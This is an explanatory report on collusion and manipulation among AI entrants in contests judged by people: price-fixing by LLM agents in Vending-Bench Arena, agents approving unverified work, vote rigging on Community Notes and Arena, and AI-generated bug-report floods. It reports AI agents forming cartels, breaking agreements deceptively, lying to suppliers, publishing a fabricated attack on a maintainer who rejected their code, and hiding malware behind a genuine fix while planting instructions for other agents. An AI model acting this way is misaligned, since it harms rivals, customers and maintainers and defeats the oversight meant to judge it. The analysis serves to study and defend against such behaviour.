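The three-bidder example shows how an agency can lower the price. Edelman and colleagues expect independent bids to settle where no advertiser would rather have the slot above its own at the price being paid for it. The second advertiser makes (4 − 2) × 100, or $200 an hour. It would make more in the top slot if clicks there cost less than $3, so it has a reason to keep its bid at $3 or above. The first advertiser therefore pays at least $600 an hour.

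If the first two advertisers share an agency, the agency can lower the second advertiser's bid to $2.01. The first advertiser then pays only $402. The ads stay in the same order and get the same clicks, so people who use the search engine would notice nothing. The third advertiser can't exploit the low bid, because a click is worth $2 to it and taking a slot would cost more than that.

The saving can also depend on an advertiser outside the scheme. Suppose the agency represents the first and third advertisers, and withdraws the third one's bid, which wasn't winning a slot. If the search engine sets no minimum price, the second advertiser now gets its clicks for free and makes $400 an hour. It would want the top slot only if clicks there cost less than $2, so it can lower its bid from $3 to $2. The first advertiser then pays $400 instead of $600.

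Decarolis and colleagues found that a different auction, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, raises more revenue and is more efficient when bidders share an agency, even though it has a reputation for being easy to collude in. Each advertiser pays for the clicks that the others lose because it takes part. An independent advertiser always does best by bidding what a click is worth to it, so it has no reason to lower its own bid when an agency lowers someone else's.

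### High prices without an agreement

Sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high without an agency or any communication, if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose n identical sellers all charge the monopoly price and split a profit of 1 per period. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost the whole profit once, after which everybody sells at cost and earns nothing. Let δ, the discount factor, be the present value of one dollar earned next period. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if:

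(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To sustain collusion, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and ten need at least 0.9. Ten sellers who can change their prices every day easily meet this condition, because a dollar tomorrow is worth nearly as much as a dollar today. But the calculation assumes that everyone notices a price cut immediately. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium, so sellers who meet the condition can collude but won't necessarily do so.

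Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple learning programs can collude. In their simulations, each program kept a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, and it updated the table with the result. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

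Two such programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to the old level, so the programs had learned something like the threat of a price war. With more sellers the share of extra profit shrank, but it was still over half with four.

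Looking for retaliation will not catch every case, though. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues consider a seller whose program does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have. A second seller chooses its prices to profit from that program. Prices end up close to the monopoly level even if the second seller never reacts to the first seller's prices.

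Whether agents collude also depends on the rules of the contest. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. Bids drifted well below what the items were worth when winners paid their own bids and bidders learned nothing else about the auction, but not when winners paid the second-highest bid. A bidder that pays its own bid does best by outbidding its rival by the smallest possible step, which makes it easy for both to return to low bids after a round of experimenting.

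Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first kind of auction more competitive. The usual worry is that publishing results reduces competition by helping a cartel catch members who cheat. In an arena, publishing every entry and its ratings could have both effects, because it would show low-effort entrants what would have won and also show colluding entrants who broke the agreement.

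### Language models that set prices

Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude, so they are unlikely to be a threat in a real market. Language models are much quicker. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could write notes to itself, but could not contact its rival. Within 300 rounds, prices were above the competitive level.

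Small changes to the instructions affected prices. Agents charged more when the instructions stressed protecting long-run profit than when the instructions also mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Neither version mentioned collusion. In their notes, the agents raised concerns about price wars. Results were similar in auctions.

Models that can talk to one another collude more extensively. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes eight-round auctions in which the agents could message one another. All the models tested used the messages to agree on price floors and enforce them, although their instructions didn't suggest it. Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that an Anthropic experiment with several agents also ended in price cooperation, as well as sabotage.

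The longest series of such contests is Vending-Bench Arena, run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. In a simulation of one year, each model runs a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. The machines stand at the same location, and the models can email each other.

| 2026 | Competitors | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel |
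| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | The models made price agreements and broke them 14 times |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

The February cartel priced standard items at $2.50 and water at $3.00, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. In June, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals despite starting cartels.

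The July games show how fragile an agreement can be. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the models emailed one another under human names, knowing that the others were models but not which ones. They could also write to a "management" address, which always replied that it might or might not act on a report but never acted.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If every buyer chose the cheapest machine, the one-cent cut would triple Sol's sales. Overnight, Opus 5's water sales fell to zero. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

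In theory, three sellers can sustain such a price agreement with a discount factor of only 0.67, and these three had a simulated year ahead of them. Sol still broke the agreement immediately. Customers gained very little, because prices stayed close to the agreed level. After Opus 5 matched Sol's new price, both were still charging 64 cents more than they had paid for the product.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't disclose it for a week. During that week, Kimi K3 faced lower prices from both rivals. Kimi K3 ended with about $3,200, less than half of what either rival made.

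Models differ widely in how readily they collude, even between versions from the same developer. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The incentives were much the same, so the difference probably came from training. Opus 5.5 still lied to its suppliers, so the training didn't make it honest in general.

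Once agents have started colluding, removing the reward may not stop them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to verify each other's work. The agents could not satisfy the verification rule, and the reward favoured acceptance, so many pairs learned to approve work they had not verified. They continued after the researcher told them the reward had ended.

When one agent in a pair was replaced, the newcomer did not accept unverified work, but the agent that stayed still did. While the reward was still in place, the pair colluded again, even if the newcomer was a different model. Wiping the agents' memory or repairing the fault that had made verification impossible ended the collusion every time. The simpler pricing programs, by contrast, stop colluding when they meet a new rival. An agent that remembers earlier contests may therefore collude in a new arena too.

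### What entrants could share when one entry wins

Sellers collude to raise prices and share the gains, but judges in an arena don't pay for entries. If only one entry can win, collusion can't increase the total number of wins. Entrants can still collude to save effort, take turns winning, or avoid competing with each other.

Suppose n equally good entrants compete for an approval worth 1 in every round. Competing hard costs each of them e, and coasting costs nothing. If they all coast, each still wins 1/n of the time. An entrant that tries slightly harder than the rest wins one round for certain, and from then on everyone competes hard. Coasting can last if:

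δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n + e)

With two entrants and an effort cost of 0.5, this gives a threshold of 0.5, the same as for two sellers. If effort costs only 0.1, the threshold rises to 0.83, because entrants save too little by coasting together to make the arrangement worth protecting. Entrants therefore have less reason to collude when drafting takes little effort. But outside AI writers on Community Notes still have to pay for their searches, so they would gain most from colluding to skip fact-checking.

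An agreement to coast is also hard to enforce when ratings are noisy. Rivals can see a vending machine's price, but an entrant that loses in an arena can't easily tell whether the winner worked harder or got lucky. And an open arena keeps admitting newcomers, who can beat coasting insiders with ordinary effort.

Taking turns suits a contest where being first brings most of the benefit. Two developers could time their releases so that each has three months at the top of Arena's ranking, without rushing out an improvement in between. The two would have to trust each other, and every other leading developer would have to stay behind them.

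Competing agents would find it much harder to fix individual votes on Arena. A model isn't told which rival it faces or shown the other answer, so it can't lose on purpose to a partner and still try hard against everyone else. Its only option would be to do badly on certain kinds of question, which would lower its score against every opponent.

Dividing topics is easier, and it may help the judges. Suppose two AI writers can each submit 100 notes a day. A post has a 10% chance of getting an approved note if one of them writes about it, and a 15% chance if both do. If both writers cover the same 100 posts, readers get 15 approved notes and each writer wins 7.5 approvals on average. If they split 200 posts, readers get 20 and each writer wins 10. An operator might well ask them to split posts this way.

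The harm comes later, if writers that no longer have rivals on their posts check their sources less carefully. If their success rate fell from 10% to 7%, readers would get 14 notes, down from 15 before the split. The writers' total would also be slightly lower, but they would have done less work, so whether they gained would depend on how much the saved work was worth to them.

Agents may not need to discuss such a division. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, found that language models selling several products in a simulated market came to specialise in different ones without being told to collude. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes agents that chose between two meaningless options and came to agree, with no reward for agreeing. A shared convention such as "leave a post alone if another writer got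 there first" would be enough to divide the work on Community Notes.

### One owner, or one model

An owner with several accounts, as X has on Community Notes, can coordinate them without trust or threats. Like the advertising agency, it can have each account do whatever is best for the group. In the repeated game, a single owner makes n equal to 1. No other owner can break the agreement, so the required discount factor is zero.

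A company that owns several accounts can decide how much work goes into all of their entries. This matters most where those accounts are the only serious entrants, because judges may see several entries and assume that each author had a reason to outdo the others. If there are strong outside entrants, the company's accounts still have to beat them.

Separate companies can also behave alike because they build on the same model. Suppose five AI writers each have an even chance of skipping a post that is worth correcting but hard to research. If they decide independently, all five skip it about 3% of the time. If they use the same model and always make the same choice, all five skip it 50% of the time. Li and Bakker's AI writer already used one of X's Grok models for its research, as X's own Community Writer does.

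Entrants that use the same model can all skip the same posts without colluding. If those posts would have won approval, the entrants lose by skipping them, and a developer can profit by switching to another model. Competition should then reduce the problem. A shared habit that benefits the developers is more worrying. For example, if a model stops researching once a draft looks good enough to win, every developer that uses it saves money and none falls behind the others.

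The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that approval arenas are free of collusion, because nobody can calculate how good the entries would have been if every agent had tried harder. Economists looking for price-fixing often have such a baseline, since they can calculate what a competitive price would be. Isolating agents may not reliably prevent collusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that supposedly isolated agents under evaluation had communicated with one another.

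An operator could test for collusion by adapting the method Calvano and colleagues used when they forced one program to cut its price. It could enter a strong agent of its own on a random sample of topics and watch how the other agents respond. If their work quickly improves on only those topics, they had probably been doing less than their best.

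## How much can a hostile entrant or a bloc of dishonest voters achieve?

Entrants that collude to save effort still want approval for its own sake, but a hostile entrant may want it only to gain access, like a contributor who sends useful fixes to a software project for a year and then adds malware. Another may corrupt the voting with accounts that rate dishonestly. A third may pressure the judges so that refusing an entry is more trouble than accepting it. Researchers have measured vote corruption in some detail, mostly in simulations, but the evidence on the other two tactics comes from a few cases.

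### Hiding accurate notes

Bridging makes it hard for a crowd of like-minded accounts to get a note shown on Community Notes. Keeping a good note hidden is easier, because notes stay hidden unless they win broad agreement.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published scoring program on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Dishonest raters rated poor notes normally but rated notes good enough to publish as if they were unhelpful.

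When about 20% of raters did this to notes on one side of the viewpoint scale, X's program published almost none of the helpful notes on that side, while notes on the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could hide at least 90% of the targeted notes.

X's program ignores raters who disagree with more than a third of its verdicts. This filter worked well while dishonest raters were rare. But once those attacking good notes on both sides made up more than about 12% of all raters, they changed so many verdicts that the filter no longer caught them.

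The real programme had about 1.15 million raters in the data that Truong and colleagues used, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. But an attacker who wants to protect only a few posts can concentrate on the notes attached to them. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, and 5% to 20% of those is about 5 to 18. This is a rough guide, because the scoring program also uses each person's ratings of other notes.

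Even when every rater in the simulation was honest, the program failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the basic setting. The share fell to 1.3% when every rater rated every note, so a helpful note may go unpublished because it had too few ratings, not because of an attack.

Indicator found what may be the first documented case of political manipulation on Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts coordinated their ratings and notes on 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others tied to the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes unhelpful and wrote their own notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

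Visible notes on these tweets lost their status more often than usual. The identical wording is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but it isn't good evidence that they caused the losses. A prime minister's posts also attract honest partisans during an election. Some of the group's objections were correct, and some of its attempts failed. Nobody has established who ran the accounts.

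An operator could look for a sudden drop in published notes on one side. Truong and colleagues warn that the program's estimates of which side a note is on become less accurate under attack, so the operator would need an independent way to classify notes.

### Faking agreement between opponents

Getting a bad note published takes more planning. Because X's program infers viewpoints from past ratings, a group of accounts can build rating histories that make them look like opponents, then all approve the same note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus" in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X.

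They used real ratings to calculate how many notes an attacker could push over the 0.40 helpfulness threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. They included only notes whose status X had not yet locked.

| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Share movable by accounts with viewpoints reached in the simulation | Share movable by accounts with the full range of viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
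| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that the attacker's accounts can take positions as extreme as those of any real rater. The simulated accounts did not manage this, and the figure for the positions they did reach is 7.0%. In both cases the attack could not get the worst notes approved, so it is mainly a threat when a note is already fairly close to approval.

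The attack would also be cheap if the core formula were the only defence. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 a note, nearly all of it for ten phone plans at $3 a month, because X requires raters to verify a phone number.

X's other defences make this figure a lower bound. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in unusual ways, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both make it harder to reuse accounts. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but this hardly affects accounts that already pose as opponents. Once a bad note is visible, more people rate it, so it may soon disappear.

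Selvam and colleagues added another check, which X has deployed. Attackers have to choose which notes to rate, so X now recalculates each score using only ratings that it asked contributors for. If the new score differs too much from the original, X doesn't show the note. In their cost model, if only a random 1% of accounts could rate any given note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. They do not report how much the deployed version raises the cost.

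As they describe it, this check can only stop X from showing a note. It doesn't help when dishonest raters vote down an accurate note, as Indicator's five accounts were trying to do.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. X's program in effect plots the ratings by the raters' viewpoints, fits a straight line through them, and takes the line's height at the neutral midpoint as the note's helpfulness. If all the approving raters are on one side, a low rating from someone at the far end of that side tilts the line and can raise it at the midpoint. Laprevotte points out that nobody has formally described what this kind of ranking guarantees, so researchers have to discover such behaviour by testing.

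An AI writer that bought approvals for its notes would make those notes visible and could also raise its daily quota. If it had a hit rate of 10% over its last 100 notes, ten more approvals among those notes would raise its quota from 50 notes a day to 500.

### Moving a model up Arena's ranking

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena's blind voting gives limited protection against dishonest voters, because models have recognisable habits of wording. A simple program could tell a chosen model's answers from others with over 95% accuracy, and a dishonest voter could use it to vote for that model whenever it appeared.

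The researchers added dishonest votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 dishonest votes, and raising the fifth model to first took 3,127. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models had fewer votes, one model climbed four places with 381.

The bigger obstacle is that Arena picks the models for each conversation. To cast those 3,127 votes, the attacker would have to start about 206,000 conversations, nearly all of which would not include the target model.

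In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that dishonest voters can also help a chosen model by voting in conversations where it doesn't appear. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can, for example, lower the score of the model ranked just above the chosen one. In their main simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes raised models that started around 92nd of 129 by about ten places. Voting only when the chosen model appeared raised them by about four. Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but the average in this simulation was about 2,000 votes per place.

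New models are the easiest to move. Suppose a model would win half its votes honestly, and a share f of its votes comes from people who always choose it. It then wins (1 + f)/2 of the total, and its score rises by:

400 × log₁₀((1 + f) / (1 − f)) ≈ 347 × f

If 3% of the votes on a model are dishonest votes in its favor, it gains about 10 points. That takes 30 dishonest votes for a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena's public ranking, and 1,500 for a model with 50,000. Arena's growth therefore protects well-established models much better than new ones. New models may also appear in more battles, which makes them easier for an attacker to find.

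Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on Arena without any defences would cost about $440, mostly to build the program that recognises the model. Arena already had some defences and added more while working with them. According to LMArena, by May 2025 it had automated bot checks on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a search for suspicious voters. It also delayed updates to the ranking so that staff could deal with problems by hand. It was planning further statistical checks and optional user accounts.

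These measures make an attack harder but can't rule one out. Both teams tested a check that compares each person's votes with normal voting patterns. It caught careless attackers but often missed those who voted normally much of the time. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes in which a much weaker model beat a stronger one. Even with the strictest version of this filter, their attacker gained at least six places. The filter would also discard honest votes for an underrated model.

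Huang and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing could stop a rich attacker from hiring many real people to vote. They add that developers can recognise their own models' answers more reliably than outsiders can, so the entrants with the most to gain also have the best means of cheating. Arena told them in January 2025, before the company was worth billions, that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. However, a careful attack would look much like ordinary voting.

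### Putting pressure on the person who says no

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the new code to take part in submitting it. The agent responded by publishing an attack on his character, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

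The agent also linked to the attack in a comment under its rejected submission, writing "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attack was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. According to activity records on The Shamblog, the agent published it eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work. It later published an apology.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have supervised the agent mostly with replies of five to ten words. The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, but did not tell it to attack anyone. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the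 attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an AI.

Whichever is true, the attack took the agent's owner almost no effort, while Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He thinks the reply limited the damage, but he had the time and technical knowledge to write it. Even rare attacks could make judges more lenient. If one refusal in 100 led to a dispute that took 20 hours to handle, disputes would add an average of 12 minutes to each refusal. A maintainer, especially a volunteer, might then find it easier to accept a doubtful change.

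This kind of pressure depends on knowing who the judge is. Open-source projects usually show who refused a change. Arena's voters are anonymous, so an entrant could pressure the operator but not individual voters. Community Notes contributors use aliases, which give them some protection unless someone connects the alias to a person.

An agent can also combine pressure with deception. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious run, an agent powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malware into a real open-source project. It hid the malware behind a genuine bug fix, so a maintainer who checked only whether the bug was fixed would have seen good work. It also invented identities to win over the maintainers and planted instructions for other coding agents.

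### A good record and one betrayal

Judges short of time tend to trust entrants whose past work was good. This works well when the main risk is carelessness, because careless entrants usually make mistakes early. It works less well against an entrant that can choose when to cause harm.

Suppose an entrant earns 1 a day from honest work and values each day's earnings at 99% of the previous day's. Staying honest forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If the operator would expel it after one betrayal, the entrant does better to stay honest when betrayal would bring in 60, but to betray when it would bring in 300, whether it has been honest for a day or for three years. An entrant that cares only about next week's election places no value on later earnings, so even a small prize may be enough to make it betray.

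Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entrants are waiting for such an opportunity and the rest are honest. After each entrant has submitted 100 perfect entries, the judges still can't tell the dishonest entrants from the honest ones. If an honest entry is worth 1 to the judges and a betrayal is worth −300, then on the day all ten betray the judges, the average entry from this trusted group is worth 0.99 − 3.00, or about −2.

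A long record can also let an entrant achieve more if it turns hostile. On Community Notes, successful writers get larger quotas and earlier access to posts, though a writer that turns hostile still has to fool the raters with each note. Software is more exposed because a single accepted change can reach everyone who installs the next version.

*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) discusses two software attacks in which a contributor's good record did not protect users. The xz backdoor, a hidden way into computers through a widely used compression tool, came from a contributor who had spent years earning the project's trust. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through accounts that attackers had taken over from honest, trusted developers.

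AI agents can build such records much faster than people. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called Kai Gritun that submitted correct fixes to popular projects without disclosing on its profile that it was an AI. It quickly earned a reputation that would have taken a human developer months to build. The report compares the agent's methods, but not its intentions, with those behind the xz backdoor.

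An agent's record is also weaker evidence than a person's, because its owner can replace the model or rewrite its instructions overnight. MJ Rathbun's owner switched between models from several companies while the agent kept the same name and account. Chiang argues that recent limits on who may contribute to open-source projects reduce poor submissions but do not solve the problem of trust. Projects also need more reviewers and tighter control over what trusted accounts can do.

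## What happens when submissions outgrow the time of the people who judge them?

Judges can run out of time even if every entrant is honest. An entrant gets the full benefit of an extra submission, but most of the burden falls on the judges, who have to review it, and on the other entrants, who get less of the judges' time. Together, entrants can therefore submit too much, just as boats can overfish a lake that is open to everyone.

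### When a long shot is worth submitting

Suppose a company pays $500 for each report of a real security flaw. A researcher gains by submitting a report if:

chance of success × prize > researcher's own cost

If the report takes $200 of work, it is worth submitting when its chance of success is above 40%. If an AI agent can produce it for $1, a chance above 0.2% is enough. Among reports that are barely worth submitting, the company then has to review 500 to find each real flaw, up from 2.5. The average report is more likely to succeed than these. The researcher doesn't count the company's time when deciding whether to submit.

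Suppose each review costs the company $50 of staff time, and fixing a real flaw is worth $2,000 to the company and its users. Counting everyone's costs and benefits, a report is worthwhile if its chance of success times $2,000 exceeds the cost of writing and reviewing it.

| Cost of writing a report | Researcher submits if the chance is above | Worth writing and reviewing if the chance is above |
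|---|---|---|
| $200 | 40% | 12.5% |
| $1 | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The prize used to be too small to attract some worthwhile reports, because writing them took so much work. Reports now take little work to write, so the prize also attracts reports that aren't worth the time needed to review them.

Staff would still run short of time if reports got better. Suppose half of all reports are valid, and the staff review ten a day, chosen at random, and pay $500 for each valid one they read. If N reports arrive each day, each earns an average of (10/N) × 0.5 × $500, or $2,500/N. Researchers will add reports until that average falls to the cost of producing one. They submit 12 or 13 a day if a report costs $200, and 2,500 if it costs $1, which leaves about 1,245 valid reports a day that the staff never read. In both cases, the company learns of five flaws a day, and the researchers spend roughly as much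 on reports as they win in prizes.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

The volunteers and staff behind curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, began paying for security reports in April 2019. Over nearly seven years they paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed flaws. In the early years, more than 15% of reports described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as the team received a flood of AI-written reports of imaginary flaws, so they had to review more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from fewer than seven.

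The curl team asked submitters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. Anyone the team banned could open a new account. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

Money was probably only part of the cause, because reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year.

Reports to curl dropped off in February, when the project also moved them to a different platform, and then rose to a new high. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April blog post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI, but the junk had gone, and 15% to 16% described real flaws. At the doubled volume, curl was receiving reports of real flaws at least six times as often as in 2025. The number of reports that did not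 describe a real flaw also rose, from at least 95 to about 169 in the time curl took to receive 100 reports in 2025, although more of these now identified an ordinary bug.

Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Better AI tools are therefore a more likely reason for the improvement than curl's decision to stop paying. That decision didn't keep the number of submissions down for long, presumably because people who find flaws still get public credit and looking for flaws now takes so little effort.

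By summer the curl team was exhausted, and it refused all security reports throughout July. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Outsiders can now help assess them, but attackers can read them before there is a fix. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026 by November, almost as many as the bounty had ever paid for.

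### An AI entrant that checked its work first

While curl was overwhelmed by bad reports, some AI entrants were already submitting good ones. In June 2025 an AI agent built by the security company XBOW reached first place in the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from outside researchers. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the results of the agent's nearly 1,060 submissions.

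| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Company fixed the flaw | 130 |
| Company accepted the report | 303 |
| Someone had already reported the flaw | 208 |
| Informative, but needed no action | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

Companies accepted 49% of the XBOW reports they had decided on, about ten times the share of curl's reports that year that described real flaws. The figures for XBOW are its own, and it was advertising a product, but the recipients decided which reports to accept.

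XBOW's agent tested each finding before submitting it. For example, if it claimed it could run its own code on a web page, an automated browser visited the page to see whether the code ran. Staff then reviewed each report, because HackerOne requires this for automated tools. These checks mean more work for XBOW per submission and less for the companies, so an entrant that only wanted the next bounty might skip them. XBOW also wanted a good public record and used the companies' verdicts to improve its agent. XBOW (2025) reports that this feedback helped it reduce false alarms, and that it reached first place worldwide that August.

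A careful AI entrant can save judges' time. On Community Notes, AI writers needed a third as many ratings per visible note as human writers did. But a careful entrant can also produce good work faster than anyone can deal with it. For example, about 45% of XBOW's findings had not yet been fixed.

### When most of the findings are real

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in widely used software. Its reports need time from the same maintainers who review bounty submissions, although the project doesn't compete for bounties. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of findings, including those by its other models.

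| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

People are the bottleneck in both reviewing candidates and fixing flaws. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and they confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

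Critics report fewer fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 fixes and 4,866 further reports to maintainers. Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws.

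The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 11,813 new findings but only 15 new fixes between early September and early November. Anthropic's broader count shows 208 new fixes over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. Even at that faster pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws if Anthropic reported no more.

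Findings also lose value while they wait. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding the same flaws first, though some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

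Judges short of time would normally start with the most serious reports, but they need reliable severity labels to do that. Garrity of VulnCheck compared the ratings for findings that both Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When nearly every report is labeled urgent, the label hardly helps judges decide what to read first.

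### Sending the checking to the maintainers

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends projects reports that no person has reviewed, but only if they ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

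The curl project signed up and received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers judged that five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The reports were also far too long. The maintainers are grateful for the bug reports but may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

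Five of curl's 45 reports (11%) were real vulnerabilities, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed. Nobody had reviewed the curl reports beforehand, and curl is an unusually well-tested program whose maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The firms also count a finding as valid if it is a duplicate or if the maintainers will never want to fix it. A correct report can still not be worth a maintainer's time, just as raters on Community Notes rejected many accurate notes because the post didn't need one.

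But maintainers can't safely ignore such reports. In September an Anthropic researcher used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The curl team confirmed it within hours and moved its next release up by two weeks.

More checking by the sender might help. Cornelißen's own small service checks each AI finding and gives maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. The service averages eight reports per project and Anthropic averages seven and a half, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference. The quality of the evidence might explain it, but so might the choice of projects or the time they have had to respond.

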